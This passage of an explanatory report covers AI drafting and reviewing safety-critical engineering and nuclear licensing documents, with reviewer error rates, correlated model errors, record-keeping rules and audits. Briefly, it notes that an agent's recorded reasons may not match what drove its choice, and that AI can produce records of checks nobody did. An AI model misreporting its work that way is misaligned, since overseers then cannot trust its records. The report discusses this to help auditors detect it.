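Engineering firms can expect the same time pressure. If tracing one value to its source takes three minutes, a 400-value report takes 20 hours, so a checker with a 40-hour week can check two reports. If the AI drafts five reports a week and the firm wants them all signed, the checker has 1.2 minutes per value and will have to approve most values without tracing them. The firm should therefore limit the number of drafts to what the checker has time to trace, so that the deadline doesn't determine how thoroughly each report is reviewed.

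### What a second AI adds

An AI reviewer can read all 400 values for a few cents, and it will check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One commented that the AI had found a problem in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. If the AI read the code correctly, the problem makes the paper's core data wrong.

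Shen and colleagues measured how often AI reviewers catch errors that are hard to see. They took 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong when judged by stricter tests and a closer reading. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests.

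| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

Shen and colleagues count about 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests as wrong. Suppose 1,000 such patches go to a reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong ones and 91% of the correct ones. It accepts about 75 wrong patches and 758 correct ones, so 9% of the patches it accepts are wrong. A firm would benefit from halving its error rate for roughly ten cents a review, but it couldn't treat the reviewer's approval as showing that a particular patch is right.

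The AI reviewers had a hard task because every wrong patch had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the original problem report may not have required what the stricter test checked. If anything, the poor result is more believable because two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way. No humans reviewed the same patches, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better.

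*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of code changes with known defects. The best AI reviewers caught about a third of the defects, and the paper recommends that they assist human reviewers rather than decide what gets merged. The quality of a reviewer's comments can also be a poor guide to how many defects it finds. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

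### When two reviewers miss the same thing

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, about 10 out of 1,000 errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 100 get through, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. Each reviewer's own record looks identical in both cases.

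Most pairs fall in between. If both reviewers miss a share p, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

both miss = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have that correlation, both would miss 1% + 0.39 × 9% ≈ 4.5% of faults. Adding the second reviewer would therefore cut the misses by about half, compared with nine-tenths if the reviewers were independent.

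The same correlation means that adding more reviewers soon stops helping. The number of independent judges to which a panel of k judges is equivalent is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so using more accurate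 models may not make one a better check on the other.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade another's answers. The grading model accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. In a stress report, if the drafting and reviewing models both misread an unlabelled "60" as kilonewtons, the review will confirm the mistake.

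The Institution of Structural Engineers says that language models can't currently be relied on as independent checkers, and that a competent licensed engineer must check the work. For the more demanding checks on British roads and bridges, the designer must record which language model they used, and the checker should avoid that model and any tool built on it. Firms may find this hard because many in-house tools are commercial models under the company's own label.

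Having a different model review the output is sensible, but it may still make the same mistakes. In a fact-checking trial reported in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Google Gemma model and a large Alibaba Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the gain in reliability expected if their errors were independent, and advises measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes.

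A firm can measure how independent two reviewers are by planting errors in the work they check and comparing which ones each reviewer misses. If each misses 10 out of 100, independent reviewers would miss one of the same errors on average. If they miss six of the same errors, the second reviewer caught only four of the ten that the first one missed. The method works equally well for two people, or for a person and an AI.

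How a firm combines the verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a firm sent every disagreement to an engineer instead of taking a vote, the engineer would not see wrong answers that all the models agreed on, but those would make up at most 1.6% of cases. However, 15 models disagree often, so the engineer might have to read nearly everything. Two or three models that tend to make different mistakes would be more practical.

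The engineer can finish her own review before opening the AI's, so that its comments don't influence what she looks at. The firm then has two separate lists of findings to compare.

### Who takes the blame

Professional bodies hold the engineer responsible, at least for disciplinary purposes. PEGNL states that engineers can't blame software for their results or use it as a defence. But Ryan, Porter and Fearnley (2025), in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, warn that under this kind of arrangement a person placed in the loop may be unfairly blamed after an accident.

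Many people contribute to an AI system, including those who choose its data, train it, buy it and decide how staff will use it. After a failure, it can be easier to name the person who pressed the button or signed than to show which of these people's decisions caused it. If the person blamed had no real chance to prevent the failure, the people who did have control learn nothing from it.

Ryan and colleagues separate four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal and moral. Suppose an AI-written script reads 60 kips as 60 kN, an engineer seals the calculation, and the rod fails. The four could point to different people:

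| Sense | Question | Possible answer for the rod |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What led to the error? | A load table with no units, and a script that assumed some |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent or catch it? | The checker, and the manager who allotted the time |
| Legal | Who is liable? | The engineer who sealed it, and the firm |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Whoever could have known and acted, but didn't |

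Two examples used to argue that people can lack real control over the automated systems they supervise are an autonomous vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a tool that supports clinical decisions. The argument is weaker for an engineer reviewing a drafted calculation. A person supervising a moving car may have only seconds to react, whereas an engineer has time to check the calculation and, if in responsible charge, the authority to reject it. An engineer who seals a report without reading it had control over the report but did not use it.

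But that authority is of little use without time. The checker with five 400-value reports a week could, in theory, refuse to sign three of them. If she would lose her job for refusing, her role is in effect to take the blame when a report is wrong. PEGNL requires firms to have policies on approved tools and workflows. A useful policy would also set the hours for each review and protect engineers who say they need more.

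NSPE would extend responsibility to people who develop or deploy AI systems with a direct impact on public safety. In its position on AI, it says they should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That could cover the maker of a bridge-design tool, but it is less clear whether it would cover the developer of a general language model that someone used to design a bridge.

Ryan and colleagues propose that firms state in the safety case who is responsible for what, before anything goes wrong. For the rod, a firm might list a person who supplies the load table, an engineer who directs the AI and a checker who recalculates the stress, and find that nobody is responsible for confirming the units.

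## What records do the rules require, and what should a record contain?

A firm that makes someone responsible for confirming the units in a load table may have to prove decades later that the person did so. American nuclear regulation has required this kind of proof since 1970. Most of the newer AI-specific rules cover AI inside a product, and they require different records.

### Nuclear design records

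The main American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*. Its 18 quality-assurance criteria apply to every activity that affects a plant's safety functions, including design. They never mention AI, but they cover an AI-drafted stress calculation for a safety-related pipe support. The company that applies for or holds the licence can delegate the work to contractors but remains responsible for it.

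Five of the criteria bear directly on a drafted calculation:

- **Design control (III):** Someone other than the designer checks the design, and later changes get the same degree of control as the original.
- **Instructions, procedures and drawings (V):** These documents include acceptance criteria, either as numbers or in words.
- **Document control (VI):** Authorized people review and approve each document and each change, and the approved version reaches the place where people do the work.
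- **Corrective action (XVI):** After a significant problem, the company finds the cause, acts to prevent a repeat and documents both.
- **Records (XVII):** The company keeps enough records "to furnish evidence of activities affecting quality". An inspection or test record identifies at least the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and what anyone did about deficiencies.

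Appendix B lets the company set retention periods, subject to other regulations. Appendix A, in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires design records to be kept for the life of the plant. An American reactor's first licence can run for 40 years. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC wants to allow renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20. If a new plant received one 40-year renewal, its design calculations would have to stay readable for at least 80 years.

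When an engineer uses an AI model to draft a calculation, the safer reading of the rule about independent checking is that she is the designer and a second person has to do the check. She could argue that the model did the original design, so she is independent of it and can sign as the checker after reading it closely. But she chose the inputs and wrote the instructions, so she could easily miss a mistake in either.

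In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Unlike Appendix B, it has explicit requirements for software that companies use to analyse or verify a design. Companies would have to document and control this software throughout its life cycle and follow recognized software engineering standards. An AI agent that prepares stress calculations could plausibly count as such software. But the NRC's explanation of the quality-assurance changes doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether controlling a rented model would mean recording its version, its prompts or something else.

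Appendix T would also be limited to repeat plants. An applicant would have to name an earlier plant of the same design, leave the design and classification of its equipment unchanged, and submit procedures for applying the new rules. First-of-a-kind plants, which need the most original calculation, would stay under Appendix B. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) suggests reconsidering this limit, because a supplier might otherwise need one quality programme for the first plant and another for later ones.

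The NRC might stop overseeing suppliers itself for repeat plants. A supplier's own records would then matter more, since fewer outsiders would look at the work. Public comments were due by August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the NRC aimed to have its commissioners review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Seventy-one guides with potential gaps

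The NRC also publishes regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its regulations. In June 2023 it began assessing whether the regulations and guides could accommodate AI. The resulting report, by the Southwest Research Institute, came out in October 2024 and covered more than 500 guides. The NRC summarizes the report's conclusion as "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance could help.

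Those areas are fairly extensive. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that 71 guides have potential gaps, or roughly one in seven. The gaps fall into eight categories:

- implied manual actions
- special computations
- preoperational and initial testing programmes that may omit AI
- habitability under autonomous operation
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
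- software for critical applications
- radiation safety support
- miscellaneous, which covers training and human factors

Special computations and critical software are closest to AI-assisted design. The institute recommended new guidance on testing and documenting computations and predictions, and on data quality, rare events and fail-safe design. It also proposed a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the industry was likely to use.

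An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond:

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A formal NRC technical report (NUREG) | Revise the existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Rely on consensus AI standards |
| Interim staff guidance | Change nothing |
| A desk guide for staff | Start a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide on AI for every area | |

In September 2025 the group advised letting each subject area choose its own format, starting with topics where AI will affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. For example, a desk guide might suit inspectors but wouldn't help anyone develop a cybersecurity plan. The group had reason to be wary of relying on existing AI standards, because the institute had found that they didn't readily address the gaps.

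This is a sensible way to handle varied uses of AI, but a design engineer can't learn from it whether to file a prompt. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete. He recommended that they talk early and share drafts.

The NRC held another AI workshop in September 2026. Later that month, an executive order replaced the agency's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page last updated in November, lists the workshop, a steering committee and an AI strategic plan among the agency's accomplishments, but no new guidance for the companies that design or run plants.

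### The EU AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to *high-risk* AI systems. Most of these are either safety components of regulated products or systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and the operation of electricity supplies.

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The contents required by Annex IV include the system's intended purpose and version, how the provider developed it, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

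Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. The dates that apply are in the current consolidated text of the Act.

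These duties usually wouldn't apply to an AI system that drafts the stress calculation for the steel rod, because the system isn't a component of the finished structure and the list of high-risk uses doesn't include engineering design. Since August 2025, the developer of the underlying general-purpose model has had separate duties to document the model and inform companies that build products on it. That documentation describes the model but doesn't record what it did with a particular load table.

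Even if the high-risk rules applied, six months would be too short for this purpose. The I-35W bridge stood for about forty years before investigators needed its gusset plate calculations.

### Aviation proposals

For aviation, the AI Act works mainly through the sector's own rules. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 11 and 12. EASA intends the specifications first for the areas of aviation that the Act names, and possibly for others later. In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, which develops the guidance further and is meant to support later rulemaking.

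Neither document is a binding rule. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities outlines the evidence the agency expects for an AI-based system. This evidence includes how the developer selected and labelled the data and controls versions, how well the system withstands unusual inputs, and how the operator detects declining performance. Such evidence suits a learned component that keeps running in service. For AI tools in a design office, the paper's main test is whether someone independently verifies the output. It doesn't list the records to keep for such tools or give a retention period.

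The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 has a similar focus. It would give manufacturers a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning, and its committees planned to publish it at the end of 2026. Its main requirements would not apply to a stress report that an AI drafts for a conventional bracket, because the bracket contains no machine learning.

### Management and logging standards

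ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI in a design office more directly. It sets requirements for how an organization manages AI that it develops, provides or uses. Its list of controls includes technical documentation, data provenance and event logging, with logging required at least while the AI system is in use. An organization can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. It also largely decides which events to log and how long to keep the logs.

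A certificate to this standard shows that an auditor found a working management system, but not that anybody checked the rod. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging.

### What the rules leave out

If AI helps to design something but never becomes part of it, most of these rules don't require a record of how the AI contributed. The nuclear rules require records of the calculation and the check, but don't specifically require a record of the model, the prompt or the passages the model retrieved. The AI Act requires records about the AI, but mainly when the AI is in the product or has a listed use. There are exceptions. For example, the more demanding checks on British roads and bridges require a record of which language model the designer used.

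If a qualified engineer can follow and verify a calculation from the page, it makes little difference to accepting that single calculation whether a person or a model wrote it.

Recording the AI model version helps a firm find the affected calculations when somebody discovers an error. Suppose a firm issued 300 calculations last year, and AI drafted 40 of them using a model version that turns out to treat loads without units as kilonewtons. If the firm recorded the version used for each calculation, it can recheck just those 40. Otherwise it has to recheck all 300 or guess which ones are affected. Appendix B requires a nuclear firm to find the cause of a significant problem and prevent a repeat, so the firm may need model version records even though no rule lists them.

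The missing records can also hide a shared mistake. A file may show that one engineer designed the rod and another checked it, which satisfies the rule on independence. But if both engineers asked the same model what the load table meant, the check was less independent than it appears from the file.

### Connecting the evidence to the claim

Even with a complete set of records, a reader may not see why they justify the decision. An *assurance case* addresses this with a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore platforms.

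The author starts with the claim that matters and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the steel rod, the result might be:

```
Claim: the hanger rod is safe to use in the walkway
  Claim 1: the rod will never carry more than 60 kN
    Evidence: load table, revision B
    Doubt: the table does not explain the crowd load
  Claim 2: at 60 kN, the stress is below 237 MPa
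    Evidence: AI-written script, separate hand calculation
  Claim 3: the connection is at least as strong as the rod
    Evidence: none yet
```

The argument connecting these is that the rod is safe if the load is right, the rod can carry it, and the connection doesn't fail first. A reviewer can challenge the argument as well as the evidence, for instance because it leaves out corrosion.

The layout also shows where the evidence is weak. AI could easily produce twenty more pages supporting claim 2, with plots and sensitivity studies, but the rod would be no safer because claim 3 would still have no evidence.

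The quality of an assurance case depends on how hard people try to find fault with it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The review also found that the people preparing the safety case had treated it largely as paperwork and had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

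### A filled-in record for the steel rod

The record below is an invented example for claim 2. In it, the AI writes a script that calculates the stress, and the firm freezes the script once it passes the checks.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Stress in the hanger rod must not exceed yield ÷ 1.5 at the load in the current load table |
| Sources | Load table, revision B, confirmed as current in the document register on 14 March; rod drawing, issue 3; steel specification, yield 355 MPa |
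| Designer | Design engineer, who chose the sources and wrote the prompt |
| Model | Rented language model, provider's dated version of 10 February, temperature 0; weights not available to the firm |
| Prompt | Full text in file P-112. Asks for a script that reads the load and diameter, stops if a unit is missing, and returns the stress |
| Tool calls, 14 March | Load query returned 60, unit kN; drawing query returned 20 mm; script run returned 191.0 MPa |
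| Drafts | Version 2.0 rejected because it accepted a load without a unit; version 2.1 accepted |
| Output | Script 2.1 and a one-page calculation, with the SHA-256 hash of each in file H-112 |
| Acceptance rules, fixed 12 March | (a) Stress is at most 237 MPa. (b) A hand calculation agrees within 1%. (c) The script rejects a missing unit and returns 382 MPa for 120 kN |
| Results, 16 March | (a) 191.0 MPa, pass. (b) 191 MPa by hand, worked out before opening the AI's result, pass. (c) Both tests pass |
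| Reviewer | Second engineer, who had no part in the design and used no AI; 50 minutes |
| Decision, 17 March | Lead engineer accepts the stress calculation. The rod is not yet released for fabrication |
| Unresolved | Connection not checked; connection designer to report by 30 March. Basis of the crowd load unclear; question sent to the load table's author |

The dates show that the firm set the acceptance rules on 12 March, before the script calculated a stress on 14 March. If the firm had set the 1% tolerance afterwards, a reader couldn't tell whether it had chosen that figure to fit the result. So that readers can trust the dates, the software should add them and the log should be tamper-evident.

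The record should also include the rejected draft. It shows that the check was able to reject a draft, and a later investigator can see from it that this model tended to ignore missing units.

The entry for unresolved points keeps people from assuming the decision covered more than it did. The lead engineer accepted only a stress calculation. An engineer who opens the file in 2046 will find the 237 MPa limit, the load it depends on and the question about the crowd, all of which matter if someone wants to hang more weight from the rod.

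The firm has to store its own copy of the prompt and the responses, because the provider may withdraw the model. A link to a chat on the provider's website isn't enough, since the provider can delete the chat. Plain text is the safest format for records that people may need to read in eighty years.

A full record is a lot of paperwork for a calculation as simple as dividing a force by an area. Software can fill in the sources, tool calls, hashes and dates automatically, and one record can cover sixty rods that use the same script. Appendix B also lets companies match the degree of control to an item's importance to safety. For a minor bracket, a firm might reasonably keep only the source revisions, the model version, the script, the check, and the names of the people who checked and approved it.

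### When AI writes the records

AI can also draft much of the record. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a process in which AI agents produce audit records while they write software. Koch and Wellbrock tried it on a program of about 500 lines that tests electronic hardware.

One agent turned the engineer's description into formal requirements. A build agent wrote the code, while a test agent wrote tests from the requirements without seeing the code. Another agent ran the tests, and a "compliance auditor" agent documented the decisions. The engineer had to approve the requirements before coding began and the result before release.

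After two rounds, the project had eight requirements, 54 passing tests and six kinds of record: a requirements specification, a traceability matrix, a test log, an explanation of the decisions, a risk register and a validation summary. The engineer entered only six prompts in each round. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that such documents normally take three to five days per project.

Automating documentation is useful because engineers under time pressure often leave it until last. The traceability matrix is especially suitable for automation because a program can confirm that every requirement links to a test and that every link works.

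The trial provides much less evidence of the records' quality. Koch and Wellbrock, who were evaluating their own framework, judged the records by whether all six kinds were present and complete. No outside auditor tested whether the documents were accurate or sufficient.

A record can be accurate and still mislead. In the first round, all the requirements passed a narrow set of tests, so the file showed a 100% pass rate. The second round brought a redesign and a wider set of tests, and the agent that ran them reported ten problems, six of them major. Some came from the redesign, but the problems also included inadequate checks on the program's inputs, which the first set of tests hadn't covered.

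The trial also didn't use *mutation testing*, in which engineers plant small errors in the code and count how many the tests catch. Without it, we can't tell how many faults the 54 passing tests would have missed.

Recorded explanations of decisions need particular care because an agent's stated reason may not match what led to its choice. Agile V's principles call for recording whether a human or an AI made each decision. A firm should also mark which entries in the record the software captured, which an AI wrote and which a person entered.

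Koch and Wellbrock estimate a cost reduction of about 25 times, from $15,600 for a conventional team to just over $600. The lower figure covers only one of the two rounds. Together they cost about $1,200, which makes the reduction 13 times. The conventional figure also comes from a cost model, not a real project. Nearly all of the saving is human time. The conventional estimate includes 104 hours of work, whereas the engineer spent about four hours on each round, which had to cover both directing the agents and reviewing the requirements, code, tests and records.

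### How to find a check that exists only on paper

A thick file used to be some evidence of effort, though weak, because somebody had to spend days writing it. With AI, a firm can produce the same file in minutes, including an entry for a check that nobody did. So auditors who only confirm that every document is present will learn less than they used to.

Appendix B already asks for more than this. Its audits have to determine whether the quality programme is effective as well as whether people comply with it, and the auditors can't be directly responsible for the work they audit. For AI-drafted work, they can pick some checks at random and retrace them. If one check in ten exists only on paper, and retracing it would reveal this, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 29 is

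1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

For the steel rod, the auditor would open revision B of the load table, confirm the unit, and run the script on a load with no unit. The auditor would also ask the reviewer for the sheet with the hand calculation. If there is no sheet and the reviewer can't explain how she got 191 MPa, the firm has no good evidence that she did the calculation, even though the record is marked "pass".

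## Is auditability a precondition for adoption in practice?

One might expect a firm that couldn't pass such an audit to leave AI alone. People often call auditability a precondition for using AI in safety-critical work, but they can mean different things by it:

- Engineers *ought not* to use AI unless others can audit the result.
- The rules *forbid* them to.
- A lack of auditability *in fact* keeps firms from using AI.

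One of these can be true without the others. For example, people should not text while driving, and it is illegal in many places, but many do it anyway.

American nuclear rules require an engineer's calculation to be auditable, but not the AI that helped produce it. An engineer who gets an answer from a chatbot can satisfy the rules by documenting the calculation properly and having a colleague check it. Aviation rules similarly let a firm use an opaque tool if somebody verifies its output. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may say more soon. In September, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* that a new AI strategy would appear in the coming months.

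### Are firms waiting?

Many engineering firms don't seem to treat auditability as a precondition for adopting AI. The ACEC Research Institute reports that firms are already adopting it through individual experiments and company-wide software, often without comprehensive rules for its use. Nearly all of the institute's 21 interviewees acknowledged that AI makes technical mistakes, but very few considered this the profession's greatest concern. Many saw a larger long-term risk in failing to adapt while clients and competitors do.

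Clients could insist on auditability, but they showed little interest in how firms produce their work. One public infrastructure owner did not mind whether engineers used AI and added, "I care whether the answer is right." A couple of interviewees had seen owners add AI clauses to contracts, covering issues such as disclosure, approval and confidentiality. Interviewees generally wanted firms to document the engineering judgement behind a decision, not every exchange with an AI.

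Organizations with experienced engineers, trusted data and robust quality procedures were more confident about adopting AI than those that relied mainly on the technology. This finding fits the idea that good checking helps adoption, but it concerns confidence rather than actual adoption, and well-run firms may be more confident in general.

A large survey could measure how common these views are, but it would be weak evidence of what causes firms to hold back. A manager who ticks "lack of traceability" on a list of barriers may be giving a respectable reason for a decision based on cost. People also tick barriers they would not have thought of themselves. Researchers would learn more by observing whether use rises after a supplier adds source links to a tool, or whether engineers in one firm use AI more for the tasks they can check easily.

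Poor auditability has counted against a product in at least one case. When Pradas-Gómez and colleagues designed their agent for GKN Aerospace, they considered commercial services that connect language models to engineering software. They ruled these out because their requirements included inspectability, reproducibility and traceability, and a company using such a service can't adapt it directly. They still used AI, but built on a general-purpose agent instead, in a set-up that let engineers inspect every file it read or wrote.

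The same study identified written design knowledge as a different precondition. The agent learned the job from the company's written design practice, which omitted steps that experienced engineers knew by heart, so the team had to add them. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues say the approach doesn't apply where a firm's knowledge is mostly unwritten.

Adoption in American nuclear plants has been quick. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that AI integration was offered this year at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and accepted at most of them. Atomic Canyon launched one AI tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), in August. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), three industry organizations helped develop and validate it, and its users include Constellation Energy, which has the largest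 American fleet. Employees at another operator, Southern Nuclear, have built their own AI agents, and Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) reports thousands of documented uses.

Most of this is not safety evidence. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA answers plain-language questions using NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports. An engineer who doubts an answer can open the guide. The slides in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) note that every screenshot shows unverified output. That label is reasonable for a search aid but would be alarming on a stress report.

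Suppliers also advertise traceability, evidently because they think buyers want it as well as speed. When the reactor developer NuScale announced in August that it would use AI to search its engineering and licensing records, Nuclear Engineering International (2026) described the tools as traceable and said they would cut search times by up to 80%.

### A licensing chapter in one day

Reactor licensing is a harder case because the documents are the evidence a regulator uses to decide. Developers are under strong pressure to speed up licensing. A slide in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) puts NuScale's licensing at seven years and $500 million. It also lists an 18-month target from a presidential order and a suggested cost of $10 million.

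In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the start-up Everstar, had drafted part of an NRC licence application in one day. The department estimates that a team would typically need four to six weeks to produce the 208-page draft. Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories used Gordian to convert a preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor, prepared for the department's own approval process, into the form the NRC expects.

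Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the draft was chapter 5 of the application. Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation. Experts wrote the instructions for each step, which required a citation for every claim, set out what each section needed and included self-checks. Experts also wrote the source documents, which were all open, so the test avoided the security problems of real plant data.

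One expert then evaluated the draft and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first issue). Gordian also listed missing or inconsistent information in the sources, which is useful because such gaps can survive several rounds of human review. But it did not reliably distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. For example, if a coolant normally runs at 650 to 700 °C and must never exceed 800 °C, a document that gives 800 °C as the top of the normal range would leave no margin between normal operation and the safety limit, even though the number is in the source.

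The announcement omits the number of errors the expert found and the hours the review took. It also compares a measured day of drafting with a typical time for a team, not with the time a team took to do the same job. The test shows convincingly that AI can produce a plausible first draft very fast, but not how long an acceptable chapter would take.

The department plans to add a reviewing agent that compares AI-drafted documents with NRC guidance and judges whether they are ready to submit. It also plans a scoring system for Gordian's performance, a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and a pilot with approved safety documents from companies that volunteer. Everstar aims to compress licensing, design, manufacturing and operations "by an order of magnitude".

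### The case for a ban

Guerra and Khlaaf had argued against this use of AI four months before the announcement, in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. Their main argument is that licensing documents are meant to record how an operator came to understand and control a plant's hazards. If AI writes them, the operator may have the documents without the understanding. They point to a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application, and note that someone qualified to work on the application would not need to ask.

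They also argue that a fluent draft can hide small errors and omissions, which reviewers are likely to miss because of automation bias. A review careful enough to catch them would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They warn that attackers could corrupt a model or its data, and that the unknown sources behind commercial models conflict with the traceability nuclear work requires.

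The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* later turned these objections into a demand that the federal government ban generative AI from permitting altogether. Khlaaf had meanwhile become more worried about the government's intentions. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported on a Department of Energy scientist's presentation to an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December. Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, said the slides proposed eliminating human intervention and showed that generative AI for licensing was now the department's strategy, not just a private-company project.

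The department's announcement states a principle that answers part of AI Now's criticism, though it doesn't mention AI Now, which is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the aim was to move experts from drafting to refinement and review. NRC officials describe their own use of AI similarly. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes the NRC's chief enterprise architect, Nicholas Buggs, as saying that subject experts are there "the whole time" to check the outputs.

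This addresses the worry about unreviewed errors better than the worry about understanding. Someone who reviews a finished draft about a cooling system may not learn its weak points the way someone who spends five weeks writing it does. How much understanding is lost depends on the task. In the Everstar test, experts had already analysed the reactor's safety, and the AI rearranged their analysis for another agency. An engineer probably learns less from rearranging an analysis than from working out which accidents could happen. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection would be much stronger if an AI chose which accidents to analyse.

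Their evidence on accuracy is dated. It includes a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. Gordian works from documents the team supplies, so a test of what older models had memorized is weak evidence of its accuracy. A NASA literature review they cite is more relevant. It found no studies comparing the costs of different ways to produce safety arguments, or measuring how automation affects the people who supervise it. This lack of studies undermines confident claims on both sides, including the claim that review would take longer than writing.

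A total ban also seems too broad. Read literally, it would stop an applicant from using a language model to look for contradictions in a chapter that engineers wrote, even though this check could only help them find more errors.

A week after the announcement, the essay *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* took a position between the two. It accepts that the tool saves time and calls this use "probably fine", but objects that outsiders have no formal basis for knowing that it is fine. An NRC reviewer might ask which model version produced a section, whether anyone has changed the tool's configuration since, and whether an independent party can verify the reviewing agent's results.

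The essay proposes tracking AI agents, their abilities and their history in a ledger like those used for nuclear material. If a plant loses track of its uranium, work stops until the records match the inventory. The analogy is imperfect because a model file, unlike uranium, can be copied to many places at once. But logging the model, configuration and reviews takes little effort, and would be enough to answer most of the reviewer's three questions without a new accounting theory.

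### Does checking use up the time saved?

Guerra and Khlaaf's claim that review could take longer than writing can be tested with some arithmetic. Suppose the 208 pages contain 30 checkable claims each, such as a temperature, a reference or a statement about a valve, and that tracing a claim to its source takes two minutes:

208 pages × 30 claims × 2 minutes = 12,480 minutes = 208 hours

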